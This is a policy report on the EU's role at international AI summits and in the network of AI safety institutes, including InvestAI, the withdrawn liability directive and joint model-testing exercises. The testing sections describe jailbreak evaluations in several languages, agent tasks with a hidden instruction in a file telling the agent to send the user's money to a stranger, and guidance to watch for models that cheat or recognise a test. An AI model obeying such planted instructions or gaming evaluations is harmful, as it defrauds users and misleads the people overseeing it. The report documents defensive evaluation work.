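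All 27 member states approved the EU's endorsement and also signed in their own names. Their approval did not oblige them to take part in every project the text mentions. Italy stated that it had too few details about the public-interest platform and would decide later whether to join, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

*France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the statement's signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A British spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security. The Law Gazette reported that the US government did not publicly explain its refusal. CSIS cites reports that American officials objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism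 and its references to inclusivity and diversity. If so, the two governments had nearly opposite complaints, and a text with more on safety might have won over Britain but not the United States.

In a speech to the Paris summit, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Much of his criticism concerned older EU laws. IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* reports that he blamed the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, for enabling censorship and the EU's data protection law for driving small companies out of the European market.

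### InvestAI and the liability directive

At the Paris summit, von der Leyen spoke mainly about investment (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). She welcomed a pledge of €150 billion from companies and investors in the European AI Champions Initiative, then announced InvestAI, a Commission programme that would "top up" this sum by €50 billion, for a total of €200 billion.

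The plan included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models. Each would have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips. The fund would use EU money to take on part of the risk to attract other investors. EPC's *The Paris Summit*, a commentary from a Brussels think tank, puts the public contribution at €58 billion, above the €50 billion in the speech.

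Neither figure measures new public spending. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) says that the Commission's initial funding would come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. Member states could add money from their existing allocations of EU regional funds. The announcement identified no new money from the EU budget, and most of the €200 billion was a private pledge. The EU and the member states were already jointly financing a separate €10 billion investment in smaller "AI factories".

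On 11 February, the day of the speech, the Commission adopted a work programme in which it planned to withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. The 2022 proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the AI output that did the damage. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and completed the withdrawal that October.

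Victims can still rely on national liability law. A revised EU directive on defective products, which covers software, applies from 9 December 2026. But it deals with harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it will not help a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects.

### Did the EU trade safety for competitiveness?

Several observers saw the investment plan and the withdrawal as parts of one shift. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that competition had become EU leaders' main concern. It quoted the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promising to simplify Europe's rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Bortoletto (2025) wrote on the news site Eunews that Brussels "appeared to align with Washington". EPC criticised the summit as a whole for making no substantial commitment on safety, although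 Bengio's report had just appeared.

Von der Leyen's speeches partly support the charge. In Paris she dropped all four pillars she had proposed at Bletchley 15 months earlier: incident reporting, international alerts, common testing standards and independent evaluation by scientists. She said instead that Europe wanted to be "one of the leading AI continents" and described a way of life in which AI is everywhere.

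Von der Leyen answered the critics by saying that the AI Act remained in place. She said it gave 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27, and that safety was in the interest of business. She also promised to cut red tape. In his closing address, Macron similarly called for less bureaucracy but also for rules that make AI trustworthy, DW reported.

The AI Act did survive, and its first bans, on uses such as social scoring, had taken effect eight days before the summit opened. The duties for general-purpose AI models, and the power to fine their providers, followed on schedule. The Commission's answer is therefore sound for the frontier models that Bletchley focused on. It is weaker for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, because the EU postponed the rules for them in July 2026. It also does not address liability, where the Commission gave up a protection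 that the Act does not replace.

European worries about slow growth and dependence on foreign technology are enough to explain most of the change. American pressure does not fit the timing well as an explanation. The member states had failed to make progress on the liability directive for more than two years before Vance spoke, and the Commission must have prepared both InvestAI and its work programme before the summit. Vance's speech may have made the retreat look more like a concession than it was.

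### New Delhi, February 2026

The emphasis on investment continued at the AI Impact Summit in India. Virkkunen endorsed the leaders' declaration for the EU, after the same Council procedure as before. While in India, she also opened a competition to develop large European AI models and launched an office to help European companies recruit Indian technology workers, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). The Commission also invited experts to join a forum on frontier AI that is to map European efforts in the field.

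This time the United States and Britain signed, as did China. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) gives a total of 89 countries and international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91.

Agreement was easier because the declaration requires so little of its signatories. In the version that member states received, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), the signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a charter on access to AI and a shared library of security tools. They recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text does not contain the word "safety" or refer to catastrophic harm or loss of control. The EU endorsed this voluntary approach less than six months before it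 could start fining companies for breaching binding rules.

Switzerland, which is not an EU member, is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### What the summits changed in the EU

No summit text required the EU to change its law, and there is no sign that any of them indirectly led it to do so. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Bletchley. France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley declaration and later that month argued against binding duties for the most capable models. The declaration was compatible with both their position and the Commission's.

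Von der Leyen's four pillars offered other governments a version of the EU's own plans. The AI Act included a duty to report serious incidents and created a panel of independent scientists who can send alerts to the AI Office. Negotiators were already working on these provisions when she gave the speech, and she presented the AI Office as part of that work. The other governments did not set up the international alert system or the standard incident reporting that she wanted.

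The summits' most likely influence on EU rules is in the Code of Practice. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. The EU's Code of July 2025 calls for a similar framework from providers of the most capable models, with risk levels defined in advance by what a model can do. Providers must always assess certain dangers, including the two that the Seoul ministers had described, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. The Code and the interim scientific report also had contributors in common. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, and Daniel Privitera, who led the writing of the report, was a vice-chair of the same group.

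This evidence is circumstantial because the AI Act already called for codes of practice and some companies had published safety frameworks before Seoul. The drafters could have reached a similar result without the summits. It is reasonable to think the summits supplied ideas and experts for the details of the Code, while the duty to manage these risks came from the Act.

The EU's cooperation with other governments on testing is easier to trace to a summit, because the Seoul Statement of Intent led to the international network of AI safety institutes that the AI Office joined.

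## The AI Office in the international network of AI safety institutes

In the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024, the EU and ten countries proposed a network of the public bodies that study and test advanced AI. They wanted these bodies to use compatible technical methods. The statement suggests, but does not require, that members create tests and data sets together, exchange information about what models can do and where they fail, and monitor harms and incidents.

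The AI Office's first talks that summer were with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the American standards agency NIST. Their directors, Lucilla Sioli and Elizabeth Kelly, led a technical dialogue in Washington on 11 July. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* lists three topics: watermarks for AI-generated content, government computing power, and AI for the public good, mainly weather models. Tests for dangerous capabilities were not among them. Both sides repeated their aim of building an international network.

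The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy backed the Seoul statement but have no seats of their own, while Kenya has a seat although it did not sign. The members set themselves four tasks:

- research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI;
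- common practices for testing it;
- shared guidance, for instance on how to interpret test results;
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development, by giving them information and technical tools.

### One regulator among ten members

The AI Office is the only one of the ten bodies that supervises AI developers under a binding law.

| Member | Body | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Ministry that draws on outside researchers for tests |
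| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government research |
| EU | AI Office | Supervision of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | Coordination of existing state bodies that evaluate AI |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods and guidance |
| Kenya | Kenya AI Safety Institute | Evaluation, with no documented computing resources of its own |
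| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research and testing |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Research and testing within a state research institute |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Research, and tests of models by agreement with developers |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests, guidelines and voluntary standards |

The governments behind these bodies differ less than the bodies themselves. South Korea has had its own AI law since January 2026, but a ministry enforces it, not the institute. Singapore's institute works closely with IMDA, which regulates telecoms and media.

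The AI Office can also test models without a company's consent. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

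France is a member of the Network alongside the EU, so both the AI Office and INESIA represent it there. Only the AI Office represents the other 26 member states. INESIA does not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but it has contributed more to the design of the Network's tests than the AI Office has.

### The joint statement on risk assessment

The AI Office's clearest contribution to the Network's early work was the Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems, which it coordinated with the UK and which was up for endorsement in San Francisco. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the statement calls for risk assessments that produce findings people can act on, are transparent, cover a comprehensive range of risks, involve different groups, continue in repeated rounds and are reproducible.

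The subject mattered to the AI Office because it was to supervise such assessments under the AI Act. But the six qualities are so general that a company and a regulator could accept all of them and still disagree about whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

### The first two joint testing exercises

In a joint testing exercise, several members test the same models to compare and improve their methods. In a pilot that the Network presented in San Francisco, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One covered 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot report credits other members with "input" but does not name them, so the AI Office's part is unknown.

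The second exercise, which the Network published for the Paris summit in February 2025, had one strand on languages and one on cybersecurity. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand in full. Members translated over 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Another AI model and human reviewers then judged the answers.

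Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Mandarin, a model would begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway. The AI judge was also sometimes unreliable and disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. These results are rough because each language was tested in a single run and most had few reviewers.

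The AI Office joined the discussions and commented on the cybersecurity analysis, but there is no record that it ran a model or reviewed a language. English and French were the only official EU languages in this exercise and in the third, so neither exercise shows how well safeguards work in the EU's 22 other official languages.

### The third exercise

The AI Office did more in the third exercise, on AI agents, which the Network published in Vancouver in July 2025. Testers have to follow an agent's whole series of actions, because it might do something harmful before giving a harmless final answer. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on the exercise's two strands in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. They anonymise the models and stress that the exercise aimed to improve methods, not to rank models.

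Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents were tested on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%.

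Those figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using the tools incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi sometimes caused less harm only because they could not complete the harmful task, so better language skills could make them less safe. AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

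The UK led the cybersecurity strand. The AI Office, UK AISI and Australia ran the tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. The testers gave two open models, E and F, security puzzles in which an agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. The puzzles came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 professional-level puzzles) and Intercode (79 easier ones).

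The three bodies started with the same settings: ten attempts per puzzle, access to a command line and the programming language Python, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes). They then changed one setting at a time.

- **Benchmark:** This made by far the largest difference. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench. Model F solved about 57% and 8%.
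- **Prompt:** Instructions to reason step by step had no significant effect overall.
- **Tools:** Removing direct access to the command line or to Python did not significantly change success rates either, because agents often reached one through the other. But this took far more tokens.
- **Token limit:** Doubling the limit to 5 million solved almost no additional puzzles. Model E used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, mostly by repeating approaches that did not work.
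- **Number of attempts:** Results became more certain over the first five attempts but hardly more so after that.
- **Temperature:** This setting controls how random a model's output is. Between the lowest and highest values, Model E's actions on Intercode became more than twice as varied and its score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because other settings already limited its randomness.

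The report's summary attributes the temperature effect to Model F, but the detailed results clearly show it in Model E.

Faults in the tests may have mattered more than most of the deliberate changes. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. These problems did not always cause the failure, but in one puzzle, a wrong file name in the instructions alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

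The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly affect its results. In the strand the AI Office helped to run, temperature had a significant effect for one model, and so did the wrong file name, but most of the changes did not. The finding may not apply to the much stronger agents available now. Seah and colleagues themselves warn that a low token limit could hide what a more capable model can do.

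Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared every member's documented role in the three exercises. Singapore and the UK helped to lead all three and ran models in each. The AI Office ran models once and had no recorded part in designing the tests, which the study calls "execution without design". France contributed to the design of two exercises. The AI Office may have done more than the published reports show, because they may leave out some of the participants' work. Adan and colleagues found no further exercise up to October 2026.

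### A new name and written guidance

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the need for public trust if people are to adopt AI.

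The Network published eight points of agreement in February 2026, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Among other things, evaluators should decide what they are testing before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages. Five questions remained open:

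- whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm;
- what to test first when resources are limited;
- what information to share;
- how flexible a template for reports should be;
- how to test complete AI systems and not just the models inside them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with its first full guidance, *Best Practice*, when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, which test models that other organisations developed. It advises them to set aside 20 to 30% of the test questions until they have finished adjusting the prompts and settings, because a score on questions used for the adjustments could be misleading. It also advises them to compare an AI judge's decisions with those of humans, and to look for models that cheat or appear to recognise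 a test.

The guidance covers only tests that software can score. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps someone do harm. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next.

Members also wrote posts on the open questions. Singapore wrote about complete systems, Canada about sharing information and France about choosing priorities. UK AISI's summary lists only these three posts, but Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also cites a post by the AI Office's safety unit on the need to state which risks an evaluation tests. The AI Office therefore probably took up the question about risk models, the open question closest to its work under the AI Act.

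### Retreat or a narrower task?

The new name could signal a retreat from safety. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government says its work in the Network should promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. The change went beyond the name. In 2024 the Network had a joint statement on risk assessment, but by 2026 its members could not agree on whether evaluations should use risk models at all.

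The other reading is that members narrowed the work to what they could all support. The United States did not take part in the third exercise but hosted the San Diego meeting five months later, and all ten members stayed in the Network. The exercises had already focused on methods, and the new guidance is more detailed than the 2024 statement. Governments also still associate the Network with safety. In October 2026, for example, the G7 chair pointed to it for practical work on frontier models.

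The evidence better supports the second reading, but the narrower task has a drawback for the EU. The AI Office has to judge whether a company has reduced its risks to an acceptable level, and agreement on how to measure a model's abilities helps with only part of that judgement.

### Do the Network's methods reach EU enforcement?

No known EU document treats the Network's guidance as a standard for compliance with the AI Act. Most of the documented influence has been from the EU on the guidance. The guidance cites the EU's Code of Practice, which requires tests to measure what they are meant to, apply to real conditions and be reproducible. It also refers evaluators with few resources to a paper in *Science* on how much testing is enough. Staff of the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre co-wrote the paper, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

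The AI Office is also building expertise outside the Network. It has hired contractors to help with risk modelling and evaluation until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announced an AI Office workshop, planned for July 2026, on how independent and qualified outside evaluators must be under the Code of Practice. The workshop complements the Network's guidance for such evaluators on how to run a test, but one did not necessarily lead to the other. The AI Office's staff are a more likely link, since four of them are listed among the contributors to the third exercise and could use what they learned in EU investigations.

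As a regulator, the AI Office has good reason to want shared testing methods. It could miss a systemic risk if a faulty test understates a model's capabilities, and a company could challenge its decision in court if a test exaggerates the danger. Methods that ten governments have tried and accepted would be easier to defend, and using other members' tests could save the office from developing all of its own.

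Sharing the findings is harder. Canada's post suggests that evaluators withhold dangerous test questions and methods of breaking safeguards from the public, but share some of them securely with trusted bodies such as Network members. Developers might object if this information could reach the AI Office. UK AISI relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and they may give it less access if its findings could lead to an EU fine.

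Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission may share such information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have agreed to keep it confidential. Most of the Network's other members are not regulators, so it is doubtful that this exception covers them. There is also no publicly known confidentiality agreement between the Commission and any of them.
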